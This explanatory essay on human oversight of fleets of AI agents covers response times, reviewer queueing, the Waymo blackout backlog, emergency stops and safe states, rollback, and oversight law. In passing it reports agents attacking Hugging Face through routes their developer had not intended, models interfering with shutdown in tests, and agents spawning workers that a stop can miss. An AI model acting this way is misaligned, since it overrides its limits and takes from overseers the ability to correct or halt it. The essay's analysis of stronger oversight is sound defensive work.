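If an action is reversible, people can still correct it after it happens. Instead of deleting files immediately, an agent could move them to a folder for 30 days, so that a person who notices an error a week later can restore them. Restoring the files doesn't help if someone already needed them while they were missing, or if the harm is that an outsider has read them.

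All these arrangements work only if the action has to pass through them. A hold on payments does not stop an agent from sending out customer data, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used routes that OpenAI had not intended them to have. Some actions also lose their value if they are delayed. A trader who holds every order for an hour will miss the price, and a missile defence system has to respond before the missile hits.

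For such work, Santoro's argument is convincing, and limits set beforehand should be the main protection. But much of what companies ask AI agents to do is less urgent. A payment hold is also a limit set in advance, and it lets a person use information the designers didn't have. Companies that can wait have little reason to make their overseers act as fast as software.

### A time budget for 3,000 agents

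The company with 3,000 agents can compare its response times with the harms it might face. In the table, asterisks mark assumptions, and the other figures follow from those assumptions or from the earlier example.

In the evening, the team takes two minutes* to detect a fault, six* to decide and two* to act. At night, these steps take five*, 20* and five* minutes. The automated monitor takes five seconds* to detect a fault and pause the agents responsible.

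| Harm | Time to irreversible harm | Team in the evening: 10 minutes | Team at night: 30 minutes | Automated monitor: 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund that the company can recover for a day | 24 hours* | In time | In time | In time |
| Wrong supplier payment with a one-hour hold | 60 minutes* | 50 minutes to spare | 30 minutes to spare | In time |
| Wrong supplier payment without a hold | 1 minute* | 9 minutes late | 29 minutes late | 55 seconds to spare |
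| Corrupted records that spread past 3,000* | 7 minutes | 3 minutes late | 23 minutes late | Nearly 7 minutes to spare |
| Customer data sent to a stranger | 1 second* | About 10 minutes late | About 30 minutes late | 4 seconds late |

The one-hour hold just meets the plant designers' rule at night, because the team uses half the available time. Even in the evening, the team cannot contain the spreading corruption, so the company depends on the monitor to contain it. Neither the team nor the monitor is fast enough to stop the data leak, which the company can prevent only by controlling what agents can read and send.

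The monitor's column applies only if the monitor recognises the fault. Otherwise, only the two team columns apply, and the company has no protection against the last three harms.

The table also uses one response time for each shift. Suppose one night-time response in 20* takes 90 minutes* because the person on call doesn't wake up. The one-hour hold then runs out half an hour before anyone acts. If the payment system releases payments automatically when the hold ends, the wrong ones go out. If it keeps suspicious payments until someone approves them, the delay only means that some suppliers are paid late.

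## How many interventions overseers can handle at once

The response times in the last table assume that an overseer is free when an alert arrives. If every overseer is busy, the wait adds to the response time. Telephone companies faced the same problem a century ago when deciding how many operators an exchange needed, and the mathematics they used also works for overseers of AI agents.

### Offered load and waiting

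Offered load measures how much work arrives:

offered load = requests per minute × minutes per request

The result, called the offered load, is the average number of people who would be busy if no request had to wait. Suppose each agent in the company with 3,000 agents asks a person for a decision once every two hours. That makes 25 requests a minute, and if each takes a minute to answer, the offered load is 25 people. The company's six overseers could keep up only if each agent asked at most about once every eight hours, so the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

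Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of reviewers. With 25 reviewers it would be 100%, and the queue would tend to grow. Requests arrive irregularly, so reviewers are sometimes idle, and the team has no spare capacity to make up that time later.

Waits can be long even below 100%. For a single reviewer, if requests arrive at random and vary in length in the way the standard model assumes,

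average wait = average time per request × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

When requests take a minute to review, the average wait is one minute at 50% utilisation, four at 80%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The wait rises steeply because reviewers clear a backlog only in their spare time. Going from 90% to 95% halves the spare time and roughly doubles the wait.

Reviewers who share one queue do much better, because a request waits only if all of them are busy. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for this case in 1917. For an offered load of 25, it gives:

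| Reviewers | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 47 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | Under 1 second |

So 35 reviewers can handle the load comfortably. If the company instead gave each of them a separate group of about 86 agents, utilisation would be the same but the average wait would be two and a half minutes. But a reviewer who always deals with the same agents may understand their requests faster.

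### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers approach the same problem from the other direction. They call the number of robots that one person can supervise fan-out, and estimate it with

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it when it does. An agent that works alone for 119 minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 120. Dividing 3,000 agents by 120 gives 25 people, the same as the offered load. Both figures are limits at 100% utilisation.

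In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that the formula is too optimistic because it ignores waiting. They added waiting time to the interaction time, since a drone that waits too long for an instruction may fail at its task. In their simulations, this cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators didn't realise a drone needed them (loss of situation awareness). Even when the drones worked by themselves and needed help only in exceptional cases, the estimate fell by 36%.

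*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which operators redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets. The operators did noticeably worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, and their performance fell when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. The 35 reviewers are already busy 71% of the time. Their limit may be different because approving refunds is a different task, but a plan that keeps people busy 95% of the time needs evidence that they can still do the work well.

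Chemical plants and refineries use a much lower limit. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage for long. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

Each of the 35 reviewers would get about seven requests every ten minutes. The company would need 125 reviewers to keep that to two requests each, or 250 to keep it to one. The comparison with plant alarms is a little unfair, because an operator may have to diagnose each alarm and then watch whether the correction works, while some approvals take seconds. For requests that need investigation, the alarm limits are probably more realistic than assuming one minute per request.

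The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows why alarm floods matter. An electrical storm had upset several parts of the plant that morning. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, which left them little chance to pick out the ones that mattered.

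### When one fault multiplies the requests

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so one agent's question about a refund doesn't change the chance that another agent will ask something in the same minute. This assumption failed during the storm at Milford Haven, and it can fail for AI agents after a faulty update.

Suppose an update makes all 3,000 agents unsure about a common type of invoice, and they ask for help ten times as often. Requests rise to 250 a minute. The 35 reviewers answer 35 of them, so 215 a minute go unanswered. After ten minutes, 2,150 requests are waiting, which is about an hour's work even if no more arrive. If the company then fixes the fault and requests return to the normal 25 a minute, the reviewers can clear only ten old requests a minute, and the backlog takes more than three and a half hours to clear.

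On an ordinary day the company needs 25 reviewers and has 35, an authority margin of 40%. During the fault it needs 250, and the margin falls to −86%. To cover the worst ten minutes, the company would have to employ at least 250 reviewers, who would be idle about 90% of the time on ordinary days.

These figures assume that agents do other work while they wait and can ask more questions. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue grows more slowly, because stopped agents ask no questions. After ten minutes, about 1,460 agents would be waiting or getting an answer. If the fault continued, that number would level off at about 2,580, with 420 agents still working.

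A backlog at an approval gate delays work, including urgent work. Where agents can act without approval, the backlog delays interventions instead, and the harm continues until an overseer intervenes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But they also sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

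Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the company's taxis entered the area that had lost power between noon and 11 p.m., so some of them must have stopped more than once. Several accounts instead describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

At least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that first responders moved two cars themselves.

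City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's leaders himself. Passengers also had trouble getting through. One told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes, got out and walked.

One person could have handled all 31 hotline calls in just over five hours if each had taken ten minutes. SFCTA says that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in requests from its cars, which suggests that the same staff had to handle the few most urgent calls and a much larger number of routine ones. A few people who answered only the hotline could probably have prevented the 53-minute wait.

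Average figures would not have predicted the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43. Waymo has not said how many were working on the night of the blackout. If 70 were also on duty then, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, the average over 11 hours would have been only about 11 a minute.

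The requests must therefore have come in bursts, taken much longer to answer or gone to only some of the staff. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the cars coped well at first but that requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a company that sorts and assigns requests badly could also create spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may need help too, so late answers can produce more requests. The company may then have to free the cars in a particular order instead of answering the oldest request first.

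Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had waited partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and partly because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also says it has trained its hotline staff further, introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems and improved its ability to add staff during an emergency. But it would not tell the supervisors how many staff it had added. Myrna Melgar, one of the supervisors, told KQED that its support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

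Missy Cummings, who ran the experiments with drones and missiles, told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called for mock disaster drills. He also argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Waymo's update deals with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake might also block roads and cut phone networks, and the cars would then need help with different problems.

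### Response-time rules and staffing ratios

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Whoever answers must know what the car is doing and what is around it. The rule doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves, which caused the December backlog.

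Two other powers reduce the number of cars that need help. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet.

Another law, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that robotaxi companies will be fined if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. They will also need local technicians and have to report their response times.

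One version of the bill required one remote worker for every three vehicles. An amendment changed this to one for every five, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 600 people on duty, over eight times the number Waymo reported. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argues that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how the cars perform, including how often they request help.

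The objection is right about the arithmetic. Offered load depends on requests, not on the number of cars, so a fleet that rarely needs help can have far fewer staff per car. But regulators can't calculate the load without the request rate, and all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Even the ordinary request rate would not be enough, since Waymo's trouble came when many cars needed help at once. A better rule might require companies to show how quickly they would answer requests if all of a city's traffic lights failed on the same evening.

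### Requests from AI agents

Companies that use AI agents to write software already have to handle many permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure could mean that users click "approve" without reading, or that most requests are harmless and users are right to approve them. The approval rate alone doesn't show which is true. Either way, at 25 requests a minute, a company with the same approval rate would refuse fewer than two a minute and spend the rest of its effort on requests that it lets through.

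Users also stop answering requests one by one as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent as it runs. This leaves them fewer requests to answer, but they have to notice problems without being asked.

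Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before the company uses them, can become a bottleneck in the same way. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI use merged 98% more sets of changes, but their review times were 91% longer. The teams also differed in other ways, so AI may not explain the whole difference, but queueing theory predicts a similar slowdown. If programmers double their output and a reviewer who was busy 45% of the time becomes busy 90% of the time, the formula for a single reviewer gives an average wait 11 times as long. Reviewers can avoid the wait by checking each change less carefully, so a short queue does not prove that a company has enough reviewers.

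The number of agents is also growing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 concurrent agents. If each requested one decision every two hours, as agents in the invented company do, they would make 250 requests a minute on an ordinary day, as many as that company's 3,000 agents make during the shared fault.

### Which remedies survive a shared fault

The company can hire more reviewers, let software answer some requests, give agents fewer reasons to ask, or slow the agents down. The table compares these remedies during the tenfold surge, with 35 reviewers unless stated otherwise. In the table, a familiar fault is one that the software or the new permissions were designed to handle.

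| Remedy | Requests a minute reaching people, ordinary day | The same, during a familiar fault | Waiting after ten minutes, familiar fault | Waiting after ten minutes, unfamiliar fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 250 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 70 reviewers | 25 | 250 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Software answers 80% of requests | 5 | 50 | 150 | 2,150 |
| Agents ask 84% less often | 4 | 40 | 50 | 2,150 |
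| Agents slow to 12% of normal speed when the surge begins | 25 | 30 | Almost none | Almost none |

Doubling the staff helps much less in a surge than on an ordinary busy day. Companies can share reserve staff if their surges come at different times, but not if they all use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once. Extra people also take time to arrive and need to know the system already.

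Automated triage, in which software answers the easy requests and passes the rest to people, works well if the fault produces requests the software was built to recognise. If the fault is unfamiliar, the software may pass every request to people, as assumed in the table. Or it may answer thousands of requests wrongly, so that the queue stays short while the harm grows.

Software can be more useful if it groups requests that have the same cause, so that one decision resolves requests from 2,000 agents about the same invoice field. Grouping is more valuable when many agents share a fault, but a wrong decision then reaches all 2,000 agents, much as Knight Capital's staff spread one server's fault to seven others.

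*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often in the company's own use after it was confined to a sandbox, an area where the agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or websites without asking. Waymo's update for power cuts also reduces requests. Its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, so a low request rate on ordinary days was poor evidence of how they would cope with a large blackout. Similarly, agents may rarely need to leave their sandboxes until a fault makes all 3,000 try at once.

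The company may also use the saving to cut staff. With five requests a minute reaching people, it could go back to six reviewers, who would be busy 83% of the time. A tenfold surge would then leave 440 requests waiting after ten minutes. That is 73 minutes' work for the six reviewers, more than the hour's work that 35 reviewers faced with no remedy.

Some requests can safely go unanswered. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to a request for help. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. A company should therefore plan its staffing around the number of requests that its AI agents can't resolve themselves, and check whether that number jumps in an emergency.

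Slowing the agents is the most dependable remedy for a shared fault, because nobody has to understand the fault first. The company can trigger the slowdown automatically when the queue reaches a set length. At 215 unanswered requests a minute, a limit of 100 would start it in less than 30 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to decide, the reviewers would already have the full backlog of 2,150. The slowdown also has to limit the agents' work, not just their requests, because an agent that sends fewer requests while working at normal speed gets less oversight.

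The drawback is that nearly nine-tenths of the company's work stops, including work the fault does not affect. The company can reduce this disruption by slowing only the agents that handle the affected invoices, if it knows which they are. Some systems also can't slow down just anywhere. Waymo could stop accepting new trips immediately, but a taxi already in the middle of a junction still had to move somewhere else.

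## When stopping the system is enough

A company that slows its agents down still has some of them running, and they may still be doing harm. If it stops them all, the harm and the flood of requests should both end, whatever the fault is. It is therefore tempting to conclude that overseers need no other power. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The stop reaches every running part of the system.
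2. The stop takes effect.
3. The stopped state is safe.
4. Someone orders the stop.

People are often reluctant to order one, but whether it would work if they did depends mainly on how the company built the system.

The earlier example of corrupted records shows how much stopping the agents can achieve. After a 20-minute delay, a team that repairs 500 records a minute can no longer catch up while the agents keep running. If the company stops them, existing errors no longer spread. The only new bad records are the 100 a minute that come from outside, so the same team clears the backlog of 13,800 in about 35 minutes. The company still needs a repair team, but a much smaller one than it would need if the agents kept running.

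### Reaching every part

A company can only stop the parts of a system it knows about. Agents can start other agents, schedule jobs for later or leave work in a supplier's queue, and a list of running agents can easily omit all of these. When OpenAI shut down its models after the Hugging Face attack, it at first missed one version.

A stop that reaches 99% of 3,000 agents leaves 30 running. If the agents only make occasional, independent mistakes, the harm falls by about 99%. But if the fault makes agents start more agents, and their number doubles every seven minutes, the 30 will be back to 3,000 in about 45 minutes.

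The company can depend less on its list by blocking what the agents need instead of stopping them one by one. If the payment system rejects all automated payments, even an agent that nobody knew about can't pay anyone. This works only for systems that the company controls.

Copies of the model itself can also be impossible for the developer to stop. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that offers its model only as an online service can cut off every user. Once it publishes the weights, it can switch off its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded, so its last chance to veto the model's use comes before the release. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't switch off those copies either.

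### Stops that fail or make things worse

The gentlest way to stop an agent is to tell it to finish its current task and then quit. This works only if the agent complies, and *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that some models interfered with shutdown in tests. The company can instead revoke the agent's permissions or cut off the computer it runs on. That does not require the agent's cooperation, but it can leave work half done.

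Suppose a company stops an agent after it has told the bank to pay a refund but before it has recorded the payment. After the restart, another agent finds no record of the payment and pays the refund again. Within a single database, software can prevent this by making all the steps of a change take effect together or not at all. This is harder when the steps involve two organisations. One solution is to give every refund a unique reference number, so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same number.

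An abrupt stop also creates work for the overseers. If a tenth of the 3,000 agents are in the middle of such a task, someone has to check 300 tasks. At five minutes each, that takes six people just over four hours. The company could give agents 30 seconds to finish and then cut off any still running, but this would also give a harmful agent 30 more seconds to act.

In rare cases, stopping a system can briefly make the problem worse. Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the emergency button that sent the control rods into reactor 4. Most of the rods had a graphite section hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When these rods were fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with water below it. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. In that reactor water absorbed more neutrons than graphite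 did, so the shutdown at first increased reactivity there. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the power surged within a few seconds, and explosions then destroyed the reactor.

The effect was so dangerous because the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, leaving few in the core to hold the power down. The reactor was already unstable, because its power rose as more of its cooling water boiled. Experts have disagreed about how much of the surge the rods caused. Measurements at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had revealed the effect in 1983, but the designers had not removed it.

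Chernobyl shows that an emergency stop can have a different effect in the conditions where people most need it, though not that such stops are usually dangerous. For example, an AI company might have software that restarts any agent that quits unexpectedly and has it repeat its last task. This is useful when one agent crashes, but if the company cuts off all 3,000 of its agents at once, the software could trigger 3,000 repeated tasks.

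### A safe state to stop in

Switching off a spacecraft does not make it safe, because without power it can't keep its equipment warm or its solar panels pointed at the Sun, and it may never start again. Rule 1.17 in NASA Goddard's design guidance therefore recommends an emergency mode called Safe Hold, in which the spacecraft stays at a safe temperature and generates more power than it uses. The fault that triggered Safe Hold should not make the mode unsafe. The mode should use as little hardware as possible, because complexity makes it more likely to fail. A simple, predictable mode gives engineers time to find the fault and recover.

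The company with 3,000 agents might have a similar mode that blocks all payments, outgoing messages and edits. Ordinary software would give customers a phone number and keep the logs running. The mode should not need an AI model, since the model may be what has failed.

Making sure that the mode survives the original fault is harder. A faulty update might reach both the agents and the program that pauses them, or an attacker might steal an administrator account that controls both. The company should therefore keep the software, accounts and network connections for stopping its agents separate from those the agents use.

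A spacecraft that generates more power than it uses can wait in Safe Hold while engineers work. A company should also ask how long its AI system can stay stopped. Supplier payments can often wait for days, but a customer with a stolen card needs it blocked immediately. Unless people or simpler software can take over the urgent work, the system can safely stay stopped only until the most urgent task is due.

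Under Rule 1.40, designers should ensure that operators never lose the ability to command a spacecraft, for example by not including any way to power it down completely. A spacecraft with no power cannot receive the command to turn back on, whereas engineers can usually go to a data centre and restart the machines. Switching off completely is therefore acceptable for many AI systems, provided that the company keeps access to whatever it needs for recovery. A company that cancels every password in an emergency might lock out the staff who have to restore its records.

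Rule 1.40 also covers temporary loss of contact. A spacecraft that cannot receive commands should reconfigure itself so that it can receive them again. A company can protect itself against losing contact with its agents by giving them permissions that expire unless the control system renews them every minute. Suppose 200 agents lose contact, and the payment system allows each of them one payment of up to $500 every three minutes. They can pay out at most $100,000 before their permissions expire. If the control system fails, however, every agent stops, including those working properly.

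Some systems have no safe stopped state because other people depend on them. Waymo's taxis held up emergency crews by stopping during the San Francisco blackout. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses a harder case, an automated system that balances the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds. People are too slow to take over, so stopping the system without a replacement could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for such work only within predefined safety limits and with a fallback. They base this on standards and crisis research rather than tests, but a fallback is needed because the grid changes faster than people can respond.

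The cost of a stop also affects how early overseers can reasonably order one. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the cost of letting the fault continue for an hour and C the cost of stopping for an hour. If a stop would prevent all the harm from the fault, it is worthwhile on average when

p × H > C

If H is $2 million and C is $50,000, the overseers should stop the agents even if the alert has only a 3% chance of being genuine. If C is $1 million, the chance has to be above 50%. By the time they have that much evidence, much of the harm may already have happened. Making the stopped state safer and cheaper therefore also lets the overseers act earlier, on weaker evidence.

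### Rollback, reduced operation and handover

Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done. Knight Capital still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its software stopped trading. Overseers often need to do something else, either instead of stopping the agents or after stopping them.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
|---|---|---|
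| Stop everything | Nobody knows the cause, the harm is growing and the service can wait | Other people urgently depend on the service |
| Roll back | The harm is in stored records or a recent update, and a good earlier version exists | The harm is outside the company, or the earlier version has the same fault |
| Reduce operation | The fault affects a known part, and the rest must keep running | Nobody knows which part is at fault |
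| Hand over to people | There are few urgent cases, and staff have the time and skill to deal with them | The work is too fast or there is too much of it |

Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the software or of the data, and restoring the data can undo much more good work. Suppose the agents change 10,000 records an hour, and a faulty update at 9:00 makes them corrupt 2% of the records they change. By 11:00 there are 400 bad records. Restoring the midnight copy of the database would remove them, but it would also undo nearly 110,000 good changes. The company would do better to restore the previous version of the software and repair the 400 records. If the update had corrupted most of the changes since 9:00, or nobody could tell which records were bad, restoring the database might be worth losing the good changes.

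A restored database may also no longer match the outside world. Invoices that the company paid after midnight would look unpaid, and the agents might pay them twice. The company should compare its records with the bank's before it restarts the agents.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches or rollbacks will work reliably on AI agents. They point out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. Rollback can't undo irreversible actions, but it can still repair the effects of the others. They also argue that someone has to specify in advance the events that trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when agents face new situations. That objection applies to automatic switches, but a person can order a stop without having predicted the fault, as long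 as they notice it in time.

Reduced operation keeps part of the service running. The company might let agents read records and draft replies but not send messages or move money. This works if the harm comes from the permissions that were removed. If agents are showing one customer's data to another, an agent that can only read and answer questions may still be dangerous.

Handing work over to people only works if there are enough of them. If the agents normally answer 25,000 customers a day and each of the six overseers can answer 100, the overseers can take on only 2.4% of the work. The company therefore needs a way to pick out the urgent cases. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better than AI at interpreting an unfamiliar crisis, but that stress and too much information impair their judgement. A person who takes over suddenly, with hundreds of cases waiting, may lose much of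 that advantage.

These responses can also follow one another. The company might stop every agent, restore the previous software and restart a small group with limited permissions while staff handle the urgent cases. For infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring a person to approve any restoration decision where a mistake could cause major harm.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can stop them safely. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to override or reverse its output.

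Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room for stricter arrangements where harm happens quickly. It does not define a safe state, set a response time or limit how many systems one person may oversee. Its only staffing figure is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

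These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Agents that issue refunds and pay suppliers would therefore probably not count as high-risk.

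Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can halt AI agents or reverse their actions. A regulator could reply that nobody should sell a high-risk system that can't be halted safely. Their other criticism is harder to answer. As they read the Act, a provider must design oversight measures, but the organisation that uses the system does not have to put them in place. The organisation must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when serious risks arise. So a provider might design a good stop procedure that the organisation never sets up.

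The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. It recognises loss of control as a risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it does not discuss emergency stops for the models.

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later California passed SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as lighter and more flexible. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists SB 53's requirements as safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protection. In July 2026, Illinois largely copied the California and New York laws but added independent audits, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, up to June 2026, the strictest state proposals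 had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down. After certain incidents, the secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger.

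The bill makes some provision for people who depend on a model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that an ordered shutdown could disrupt businesses. According to Anadolu Agency, developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. They would also have to preserve the weights and records, which would help investigators find the cause.

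However, the response could be slow. The secretary would act through the US cybersecurity agency and consult two other senior officials before issuing an order, and the developer would then have to comply "as soon as practicable". One trigger is unintended AI behaviour that causes $100 million of economic damage, an amount Knight Capital lost in about ten minutes. Other triggers, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, could allow an order before any damage occurs. The order would go to the company that operates the model, so it might not reach stolen or published copies.

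Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The timing supports him, although the bill would also make developers keep stop mechanisms they could use without waiting for an order. The bill's sponsors were probably already working on it when Hugging Face announced the attack, because the U.S. Congress draft is dated 13 July, three days earlier. Reason nonetheless reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the attack.

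Thierer also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop improving. That risk is greater if the law requires only a shutdown mechanism, because a company could comply with one that takes hours to stop the system.

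## Why overseers use less authority than they hold

A working stop mechanism prevents nothing if nobody uses it. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its hacking tests after the alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but its on-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary.

Nominal authority is the control authority that overseers have on paper. Effective authority is the part of it that they would in fact use, correctly and in time. To use it, an overseer has to notice the problem, judge it correctly, be willing to intervene and then carry out the intervention correctly. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then

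effective authority = nominal authority × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of nominal authority

Overseers who are good at every step would therefore fail to use about a third of their power. Perfecting one step would raise the share they use to only 73%, while improving all four to 95% would raise it to 81%.

The 66% is an average over many faults. If overseers veto individual payments, they might block about two-thirds of the bad ones. A fleet-wide stop either happens or doesn't, so in about one emergency in three the company would have no effective authority. Extra capacity doesn't help in those cases, because a team that can repair records twice as fast as necessary repairs nothing if it never notices the corruption.

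Multiplying the four averages gives the wrong answer if the steps tend to fail together. The overseers succeed 90% of the time if all the failures happen in the same 10% of cases, but only 60% of the time if no two failures happen in the same case.

Suppose three-quarters of faults occur by day, when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a quarter occur at night, when staff are tired and each step succeeds 63% of the time. Each step averages 90%. The overseers deal with 96% of daytime faults and 16% of night faults, or 76% overall. That is better than the 66% found by multiplying the averages, but the company has little effective authority at night. Multiplying the success rates gives the right result if the company measures each step under one condition at a time, and only in cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

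### What an effective overseer needs

The most widely used account of what people need for this job comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
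- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and follow through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may not be able to.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Causal power is close to nominal authority, and the other three conditions help determine how much of that authority overseers use. Epistemic access matters most for noticing and judging, while fitting intentions matter most for being willing to intervene. Self-control affects every step. Sterz and colleagues say self-control may often be a precondition for causal power and epistemic access, which is another reason not to treat the steps as independent.

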